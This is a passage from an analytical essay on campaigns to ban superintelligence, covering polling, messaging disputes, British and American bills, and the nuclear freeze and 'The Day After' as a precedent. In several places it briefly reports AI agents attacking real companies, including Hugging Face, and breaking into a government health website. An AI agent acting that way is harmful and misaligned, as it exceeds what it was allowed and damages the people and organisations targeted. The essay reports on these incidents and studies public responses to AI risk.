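Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Roussel and colleagues report that about 60% of people in one poll supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The Observatory asked about a similar pause that April and allowed "Maybe" as an answer. Before seeing any message, 24% said "Yes" and 61% said either "Yes" or "Maybe". The samples were different, so the similarity between 60% and 61% may be a coincidence, but much of the support in polls without a middle option probably comes from people who would choose one if it were offered.

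Advocates of a ban often cite the Future of Life Institute's 64% figure. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates it. But that poll dates from May 2023 and found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, which people can believe while still wanting companies to keep developing it.

The 64% figure shows that most Americans don't want companies to build superintelligence before checking its safety, but not that they share the premise that alignment won't be solved in time. Someone could want developers to wait for proof of safety whether they expect that proof by next year or in a century. The question also doesn't mention what a halt would involve. Support would probably fall if pollsters mentioned limits on computer chips, restrictions on research, possible airstrikes or delayed medical cures. It might rise if they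 said that China had agreed to stop as well.

*Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Delaware survey, found that most Americans supported the development of AI and that a majority also wanted regulation. Support for stronger regulation has since grown in both parties, according to a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in 600 WREC's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). Republicans had previously been more sceptical of government intervention. The poll is weak evidence of support for a halt, because stronger regulation can mean anything from labels on chatbots to a ban.

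Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* measures awareness by the share of Americans who named AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. The Observatory has asked the same open question since 2022, so its surveys are the best record over time of whether people think of the danger unprompted.

| Date | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
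| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

If each of the last two surveys had 300 participants, the ten-point rise between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The author doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself, because the method is rough and some participants plainly didn't take the questions seriously. But the author thinks the upward trend is real, and suspects that faster progress in AI and the incidents of summer 2026 caused the latest rise. The dates fit this explanation, since awareness rose by nine points in the 20 months to December 2025, a period that includes the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and then by ten points in less than a year. The incidents, in which AI agents attacked real companies, may have done more to spread the idea than any story about Sable.

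People who think AI could cause extinction may still care more about everyday concerns such as rent. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. About 60% said they worried about losing control of AI, similar to the shares who worried about its effect on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). These figures predate the summer of 2026, and AI may well rank higher now. Most American adults apparently want superintelligence to be delayed, but the march in Washington had attracted very few pledges by May 2026.

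### Blunt certainty or caution

MIRI and more moderate safety groups disagree about how to talk to the public, as Alexander describes on Astral Codex Ten. When he was making grants in AI safety, he asked MIRI what it offered that better-connected groups didn't, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. Moderates think a cautious approach keeps academics, companies and officials willing to talk to them. Alexander notes that each side sincerely believes its message and also happens to think that message is better public relations.

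One argument for bluntness is that if Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone will almost certainly die, they would mislead people by calling the risk "concerning". Another is that someone who hears that AI poses "serious challenges" will probably support audits and transparency rules, which on MIRI's view wouldn't save anyone. Alexander has doubts about the strategy but can see how it might work. He writes that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI are against it, for various reasons, and wonders if exactly the right book could turn that hostility into a demand to stop.

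The case against it is partly about credibility. Alexander observes that people constantly hear warnings that would change everything if true, about falling sperm counts, dying bees or the collapse of democracy. They can't investigate each one, so they usually wait. He thinks this habit has often served people well, for example by preventing an even harsher response to feared overpopulation, but it also left them unprepared for COVID. A writer therefore has to explain why AI deserves to be an exception. Sounding more certain doesn't help much, because the people who issued the earlier warnings sounded certain too.

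Bluntness also gives hostile critics something to quote. Yudkowsky and Soares say openly that countries should be ready to bomb a rogue data centre even if the host government threatens nuclear war. Alexander considers this an ordinary part of arms control, but he would have mentioned it only briefly, because critics are eager to present it as the whole plan.

Trippenbach and colleagues would avoid mentioning extinction to the general public. They think a message as stark as the book's title may get people's attention but then lead them to dismiss it. They would start with concerns about jobs and children, then use the resulting public pressure to secure safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. These measures would also apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots, or provoke a backlash against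 what opponents call a moral panic.

Campaigning for tests and audits is attractive if the chance of misalignment is moderate, since these measures would reduce it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about alignment, a company could pass every audit and still build something that kills everyone, and the campaign would have directed public attention for years to inadequate measures. People therefore disagree about which message to use partly because of a longstanding disagreement about alignment, which polling can't settle.

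Research could settle the remaining questions at fairly low cost. None of these studies gave similar people the same argument with different degrees of certainty. Researchers could tell some participants that extinction is nearly certain and others that the chance is one in ten. Within each group, they could describe a treaty as achievable to half the participants and as unlikely to the other half. They could then ask everyone what they believe and whether they support a halt, and count how many write to a legislator. If the near-certain message convinced more people but led to fewer letters among those told a treaty was unlikely, campaigners would do better to write their next book about how governments could reach an agreement.

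## Effects on lawmakers and companies

Between October 2025 and September 2026, the demand to stop superintelligence spread from books and campaign websites to a mass petition, a British bill and two American bills. None of the bills has become law. The petition and bills are mostly worded so that people can support them without believing that alignment will fail.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

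The Future of Life Institute released a petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The petition calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy run by another group, Ekō.

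The signatories come from across politics and public life. They include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and several evangelical leaders (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

The signatories disagree about whether alignment is possible. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are incapable of harming people, so he presumably thinks it is. The actor Stephen Fry said that a superintelligence would by definition be a power we could "neither understand nor control". If he is right, alignment is impossible in principle, so scientists can never honestly reach the required consensus and the prohibition would be permanent. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even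 a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The proposal also requires public support, so people who expect alignment to succeed can sign it because they don't want a few companies to decide for everyone.

### ControlAI and the British bill

ControlAI began recruiting British lawmakers before the petition. By 11 December 2025, more than 100 supported its campaign, including a former AI minister and a former defence secretary, California Insider reported. In a House of Lords debate the following month, one peer thanked ControlAI for helping to prepare his speech, according to Westminster Brief.

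ControlAI also wrote a bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The text was online by May 2026, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to defeat or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes an almost identical definition from the bill that Sobel introduced. The definition depends on what a system could do, whatever its goals, so it would cover even a perfectly obedient superintelligence, since whoever gave the orders could use it against the state.

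Under the draft, a developer who deliberately built a superintelligence could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence. When deciding whether a developer had been reckless, a court would consider precautions against creating a superintelligence, but not precautions meant to manage the risks of having one. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

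The draft also restricts "precursors" to superintelligence. The government would monitor the supply of AI computing power, and developers would have to avoid making their systems materially better at hacking, manipulation, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. Deliberately automating AI research would carry the same penalties as building a superintelligence. If Amodei is right that AI already speeds up its own development, this clause could cover work that companies do now, at least where no person approves each important stage. The clause would apply only to activities in Britain, where Google DeepMind is based.

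On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. They also want Britain to seek a treaty when it chairs the G20 in 2027, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. But it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

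The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further without government support.

### The American bills

Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate on 23 September, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House of Representatives the next day. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was online by 3 September. It proposes a permanent ban on systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The ban would also cover systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

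The House bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft agreement prohibits training. Companies could not train or modify such systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. Miotti prefers a bill without the pause, and ControlAI has shown congressional offices of both parties its own draft, which bans only superintelligence.

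Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The objection is strong against the summary, which covers systems that only match people across many tasks, well short of what most of this literature calls superintelligence. News reports describe the introduced bills as covering systems that exceed human abilities. That test is narrower, but a court would still have to decide how many abilities a system must exceed.

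Neither bill has got past committee, and Sanders intends to try again when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The Democrats' victory in the November elections gave them 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to avoid a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, an override would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

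### What each text assumes about alignment

Sobel's own arguments are the closest to the original claim. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, written in July, he says that nobody will control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods". The central sentence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same condition, "anything remotely like current techniques". In the Commons, Sobel made a weaker claim that many people who expect alignment to be solved later could agree with. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him as saying that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control.

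The bills themselves don't depend on either claim.

| Text | What a supporter has to believe about control | When the prohibition ends |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques | When humanity is able to solve alignment |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody has yet shown that it would be safe | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
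| ControlAI's British draft | Nothing, so long as the system could overpower the state | No condition |
| American bill, ban | Nothing, so long as the system is capable enough | No condition |
| American bill, pause | Present rules are inadequate | When the new department has staff and rules |

The security argument for the British bill depends more on alignment remaining unsolved than the bill's text does. Sobel calls superintelligence a "threat actor in its own right", which is true only if it acts against the wishes of the people who run it. An obedient superintelligence would be an extremely dangerous weapon, which a government might want to have.

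A ban that requires no view on alignment is easier to support now, but it would be harder to end if alignment were solved. Yudkowsky and MIRI want a halt to end once superintelligence can be made safe. The British draft and the American ban would stay in force until lawmakers repealed them, even after a complete solution to alignment.

Two AI company employees endorsed the American bill with very different views of the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and for whom a moderate probability of misalignment is enough to want a ban. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the present course.

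### Responses that stop short of a halt

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only for the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Someone can support that request, or an emergency power to shut down AI systems, while thinking that alignment will probably be solved in time. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by ControlAI and Sobel, was online by June and proposed giving British ministers a last-resort power to order data centres to shut down. The government rejected a similar proposal from members of the House of Lords, saying that the country could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop others from developing or misusing such systems.

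President Trump has rejected both a halt and pacing. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. His vice-president, J.D. Vance, has sounded more worried. Miotti quotes him as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

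The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force. The companies promised to supervise themselves more carefully, which is a smaller commitment than *Pacing the Frontier* proposes for governments and much smaller than either bill would require. The accord might reduce the chance of an accident, but it gives nobody the power to stop a company that decides to continue.

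### What caused the shift

There are four competing explanations: the books and scenarios, the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, and lobbying. For some of the texts, the dates rule out some of these explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appears |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence |
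| 15 December 2025 | Sobel calls for a law against pursuing superintelligence |
| By 22 May 2026 | ControlAI's draft bill is online |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| By 3 September 2026 | Summary of the American bill is online |
| About 8 September 2026 | Coxon resigns with a public warning |
| 8 September 2026 | Sobel introduces his bill |
| 23–24 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar introduce theirs |

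Sobel had the idea before the incidents. Seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, he had already called for the pursuit of superintelligence to be made illegal, in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025). ControlAI's draft also already covered AI systems able to hack by themselves. Sobel's July article begins with the attack and calls it an early warning shot.

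Sobel announced his bill in July, and Sanders and Casar published their summary before Coxon resigned. Coxon's warning therefore doesn't explain either, though Miotti credits it with waking up lawmakers "the world over". Miotti also points out that the letter to Burnham came three days after the warning. The letter could have had enough signatories without it, since Sobel wrote in July that more than 125 parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's coalition, far more than the letter needed. Coxon may still have persuaded some of them to sign, and the resignation probably brought the letter more attention.

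The evidence for lobbying is the most direct, because ControlAI wrote the British bill. It had a smaller part in the American one, which a TIME article says it "consulted on". RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile account, repeats a claim that the Sanders bill "was drafted in London" and quotes the TIME article as evidence, but the article doesn't say this. The American summary appeared in September, after both the attack and the consultation, so their effects on Sanders and Casar can't be separated by date.

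Lobbying explains who wrote a text better than it explains why lawmakers supported it. ControlAI's coalition took about a year to reach 100 members, or roughly eight a month, then added about 25 between December and July, fewer than four a month. A faster rate after July would suggest that the incidents increased support. ControlAI's records of whom it briefed, and when, would be more useful, because researchers could compare lawmakers it had briefed before the attack with similar lawmakers it had not. In Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website in June, and ControlAI does not list the country among those where it briefs lawmakers. If Australian politicians came to demand a ban without such a campaign, that would be evidence that incidents alone can lead lawmakers to support one.

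Books and scenarios have had a less visible influence. Sobel's sentence about today's methods may come from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, directly or through ControlAI. An MP opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 by thanking the writer of another book, *Driven to Extinction*, according to Westminster Brief. Pessimists have also testified to parliamentary committees. Roman Yampolskiy gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), and Connor Leahy urged a Canadian committee to "fully arrest" the development of superintelligence, according to openparliament.ca.

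Lawmakers took up the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence, but they rarely mention the plots of scenarios such as the Sable story when giving their reasons. Some of their reasons came from officials instead. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in February, Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, relied on the head of MI5, Britain's AI Security Institute and warnings from Amodei. Stories may have influenced the campaigners and advisers who brief lawmakers, but that influence would not be visible in speeches and bills.

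The case that the incidents changed minds is stronger for the companies. In January Amodei dismissed a substantial slowdown as untenable, but in September he said he wanted one and gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons. He may not have given his real reasons, and by then he was also under pressure from employees and politicians. But he changed his mind after the attack, whereas Sobel's position predated it.

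### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Some critics think warnings of extinction help the companies that issue them, by making their products sound powerful and inviting rules that only large firms can afford. RedState also cites a financial connection, noting that Jaan Tallinn, who led an early round of investment in Anthropic, supports ControlAI.

Commercial self-interest is a weak explanation for the bans. Both bills would outlaw the product that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to build and could send their executives to prison. An investor in Anthropic would probably lose a great deal of money if they passed. Self-interest is a more plausible explanation for the pause in the American bill. Companies could keep selling models they had already released while nobody trained a successor, which would protect today's leaders from new competitors. Large companies would also find it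 easier to get the federal approval required after the pause. These advantages are a reason to examine who would benefit from each clause, but they don't show that the danger is invented.

The other complaint is that talk of extinction crowds out ordinary regulation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments on individual readers, but parliaments have limited time. Britain's government promised a law on advanced AI in 2024 and had not introduced one by December 2025, when Sobel blamed competing priorities. The delay began well before there was a bill to ban superintelligence, so the bill can't have caused it. After hearing from Yampolskiy, the Joint Committee on Human Rights still called for a broad AI law in September 2026, which Sobel also wants. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting might win enough votes from both parties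 in Congress to survive a veto. If those measures stall in 2027 while Democrats spend their time on a ban that Trump would veto, the critics will have a much better case.

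## Nuclear catastrophe stories as a precedent

For forty years, scientists, novelists and film-makers described nuclear war to the public, often hoping to push governments into giving up the weapons. Campaigners for a halt to AI have been telling catastrophe stories for only a few years, so the nuclear record is the best guide to the long-term effects of such stories.

### What the stories took as given

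*One World or None*, a book of essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and others, appeared in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The physicist Philip Morrison had inspected the ruins there, and his essay describes the same kind of bomb exploding over Manhattan. The contributors mostly assumed that other countries would soon have the bomb and that no defence would stop it. The open question was whether governments would put atomic energy under international control, so the book offers much the same two futures as the AI scenarios.

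In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), human extinction is already certain. A war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and people in Melbourne wait for the fallout to drift south and kill them too. Shute supposes that the combatants cased many of their bombs in cobalt, which would keep the fallout deadly for years. As far as anyone knows, no country has deployed such a weapon. The extinction in the novel therefore depends on a technical assumption that few readers could check.

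In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell conceded that nobody could know whether a full-scale nuclear war would end the human species. He argued that people should act as if they knew it would, because extinction would be an infinite loss and nobody has the right to gamble with it. That makes the assumption of extinction a moral rule, which no new finding about fallout could refute. But the rule applies to any policy that could end in extinction. Disarmament might have been such a policy if it had made war more likely, so choosing between policies still requires comparing the probabilities.

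The first nuclear winter paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three co-authors assumed a war and calculated what its smoke and dust would do to the climate. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in continental interiors fell to between −15 and −25°C. They also varied the size of the war and its targets, and found that 100 megatons on cities might be enough to cause a severe freeze. Of the six works here, only this paper shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

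A month earlier, on 20 November, the American network ABC had broadcast *The Day After*. In the film, Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City, and survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, slowly die of radiation sickness. Viewers never learn which side fired first. ABC called the film apolitical. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, found that the screenwriter's sources, including Schell's book, all either favoured disarmament or stressed the destruction of nuclear war.

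The BBC's *Threads* (1984) follows Sheffield through nuclear winter and famine for more than ten years after an attack, using captions and a narrator in the style of a documentary. *The Apocalypse Will Be Televised*, a thesis on 1980s nuclear television, argues that programmes of this kind probably confused American viewers by mixing fact and fiction without distinguishing them.

### The Baruch Plan

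Three months after *One World or None* appeared, the United States proposed the kind of control its contributors wanted. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

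The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls afterwards, and refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

More frightening stories would probably not have saved it. Both governments knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and each feared a period when only the other had the bomb. Overpeck reports that David Lilienthal, who had helped draft the American proposals, complained in 1947 that "scaring the daylights out of everyone" would achieve nothing.

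### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze campaign, which began in 1980, asked for much less. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, but not to give up those they had. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, according to Overpeck, and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to one.

Campaigners answered that doubt in a television advertisement for California's ballot measure, in which actors promised "No trusting; no guesswork" and no deal without a way to check on the Russians. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* includes the advertisement. Nine states voted on a freeze that November, and eight of them, including California, approved it.

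Congress supported the nuclear freeze movement inconsistently. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the movement with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history, because Congress had held up money for the MX missile in December 1982. On 4 May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it approved money for the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

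The campaign had more influence on what President Reagan said. In a newspaper report dated 31 March 1982, more than a year before *The Day After*, Reagan promised dramatic cuts in nuclear weapons. The headline described the pledge as an attempt to stem the drive for a freeze. The Congressional Reference Division gave the report to members of Congress.

### Worry, opinions and action after *The Day After*

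Nuclear freeze groups hoped that *The Day After* would turn broad agreement into pressure. They organised viewing parties, and one activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". More than 100 million Americans watched, according to an estimate in GBH's *Forty Years After "The Day After"* (2023). Other estimates are lower but still very large. Researchers knew the broadcast date in advance, so many of them questioned people before and after it.

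*The Day After* upset people. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) gave 37 viewers an anxiety questionnaire immediately before and after they watched the film. The average score rose from 40.9 to 54.7 on a scale from 20 to 80. Nineteen viewers answered again three days later, and their scores were back to about their starting level. The viewers were volunteers, many of them from a church or a medical school, and 13 were already active in groups raising awareness of nuclear war. The study had no comparison group. In an earlier study that Daniel and colleagues cite, a film about accidents in a woodworking shop raised men's anxiety by 14 points, compared with 11 for the men who watched *The Day After*.

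Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, questioned 370 students eight days before the film aired and ten days after. Only those who had seen it became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harm, so some of the worry lasted at least ten days. Their views on arms control didn't change. Nelson and Slem explain that those views also depended on what students believed about Soviet intentions and the value of nuclear superiority, and the film addressed neither.

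National surveys had the same result. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports telephone interviews on the night of the broadcast, 510 before the film and 418 after it. There was no change in support for a mutual freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, or beliefs about how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be.

If about 77% of people supported a mutual freeze beforehand, a survey of that size has a margin of error of roughly five points in either direction on the change. It would probably have missed a shift of three points, which in an audience of 100 million would mean three million people. But *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) lists more than a dozen studies that looked for an effect on policy preferences, from minutes to months after the film, and none found one.

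One opinion did shift, in Reagan's favour. Before the film, 47% of those interviewed refused to say whether Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, and afterwards 58% refused. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith, Adams and colleagues, 1986), which reports the survey, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

The film also made people think more about nuclear war, though only for a few weeks. For *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 people in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. Watching made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern. But when asked to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad, viewers rated it no more important than non-viewers did.

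The evidence on action is less consistent. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People felt less able to help prevent a war and had less desire to survive one, yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something, especially if they had watched. Fiske found no overall effect on people's sense of political power. Some viewers called antinuclear groups, but mostly to ask for information.

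Steyaert (1985) predicted in *When Imagination Defies Television* that the film would weaken people's intention to prevent nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing a way out. The prediction didn't clearly come true. The 63 students who answered before and after watching felt more negative about nuclear weapons, while students who hadn't watched became more favourable towards nuclear war. Most other studies did not repeat this result.

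Even the telephone calls are hard to interpret. Overpeck writes that the White House received so many that operators needed a day to count them, but Fiske reports no flood of calls. According to the script on the forms in the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (2019), staff thanked callers, told them how much Reagan cared about preventing nuclear war, and then asked whether he was "on the right track", so the answers shouldn't be treated as a poll.

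None of these researchers could randomly assign people to watch the film. According to *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation that found no effect of watching, people who felt they had some control over political events were more likely to watch. People who didn't watch still heard weeks of argument about the film. Comparing viewers with non-viewers therefore understates the combined effect of the film and the publicity, and comparing people before and after the film can't separate the two effects.

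The results are still discouraging for anyone who expects a book or film to produce support for a treaty. The Existential Risk Observatory's messages did raise support for an AI pause in 2023, but the group questioned people immediately afterwards. Another difference, which may matter more, is that most Americans had already made up their minds about a nuclear freeze by 1983, while many people have no settled attitude to superintelligence yet. Fiske notes that the media inform the young and inexperienced more easily than they change settled attitudes.

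Fiske also describes the small minority who campaigned against nuclear weapons. Unlike most people, they thought about nuclear war every day, and they believed that citizens could prevent one but that nobody would survive it. Survivalists believed that they could survive a nuclear war but that citizens could not prevent one, so they built shelters.

### The same story with the opposite moral

The White House worked out how to respond to the film before it was broadcast. Kevin Hopkins, director of the White House Office of Policy Information, had seen a preview and found it powerful. On 3 November 1983 he sent a memo about the film to Edwin Meese, the president's counsellor. The memo is now in the Reagan Library's *The Day After* (2022).

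In a draft newspaper article attached to the memo, Hopkins advised supporters of a strong defence not to mock the acting, attack ABC or complain of political bias. He also told them not to argue about how bad a nuclear war would be, since a full-scale one would end civilisation. He said they should accept the horror and talk about how to prevent it.

Hopkins then rewrote the plot so that the United States freezes its weapons and cancels its new missiles in Europe. The emboldened Soviet Union closes off West Berlin and overruns West Germany, NATO uses a nuclear weapon to stop the advance, and everyone dies because of the freeze. Hopkins thought the film could have gone this way "just as credibly". His version was slightly unfair to the campaign, which wanted both sides to freeze, not just the United States. A draft speech for Reagan in the same folder does address a mutual freeze. Its objections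 are that thousands of warheads would remain and that a Soviet Union with its lead locked in would have no reason to negotiate cuts.

Reagan doesn't appear to have given the speech, but his administration followed the strategy. Immediately after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told viewers that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that the United States kept nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them.

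Hopkins was right about the logic. *The Day After* takes a nuclear war as given, and people who agree that such a war would be terrible can still disagree about how to prevent one. The ending of the Sable story leaves room for similar disagreement. A reader could accept that a misaligned AI would kill everyone and still conclude that a careful government should build an aligned one before a careless company builds a misaligned one.

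Reagan's reaction followed Hopkins's line. Mental Floss' *When "The Day After" Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes his diary, in which he called the film "very effective and left me greatly depressed". He couldn't say whether it would help the "anti-nukes", and he concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. The passage contains no statement that the film had changed his mind about nuclear policy, although later accounts sometimes claim he wrote this in his diary.

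### The 1987 treaty

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished all the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under each other's inspection. Popular articles often give the film *The Day After* some of the credit for the treaty. Lowry, in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, writes that the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War".

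The order of events makes a large direct effect unlikely.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scraps its own |
| May 1983 | The House passes the freeze resolution |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| 23 November 1983 | American missiles begin to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators leave the talks |
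| January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev agrees to settle the intermediate-range missiles separately from other weapons |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |

Reagan had offered the core of the deal two years before he saw the film. Three days after the broadcast, he went ahead with the deployment that the freeze campaign opposed. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

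Historians disagree about the larger causes. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), points out that Reagan softened his tone in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. She thinks the film contributed, along with a briefing on American war plans and alarm over Able Archer, a NATO exercise that Soviet officials may have feared was cover for an attack. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives most of the credit to worldwide protest. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasise the decline of the Soviet economy, which made the arms race harder to afford. Admirers of Reagan's strategy say his new missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain.

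These explanations can be combined, and the best case for protest is that it helped indirectly. Reagan made his 1981 offer while hundreds of thousands of people were marching in Western Europe, partly to show that he wanted peace. Many officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted something close to it six years later, Reagan would have found it awkward to back out. Protest helped to prompt the offer, but there was no agreement until the Soviet leadership changed.

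In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell shows that Americans' fear of an imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film *The Day After* and the nuclear winter theory appeared. A year after the broadcast, Reagan won 49 states against Mondale, who had supported the nuclear freeze.

Advocates of an AI halt can probably learn most from the timing of nuclear arms control. Public pressure produced promises and a half-serious offer, which became useful when Gorbachev came to power and wanted a deal. Nobody could have counted on that, but nuclear campaigners had time to wait because deterrence, or luck, prevented a nuclear war in the meantime. On MIRI's account of alignment, nothing would similarly prevent an AI catastrophe while advocates of a halt waited.

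### The dispute over nuclear winter

Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, on 30 October 1983, nearly eight weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*. Scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting that spring, but critics could still complain that the publicity came before the evidence.

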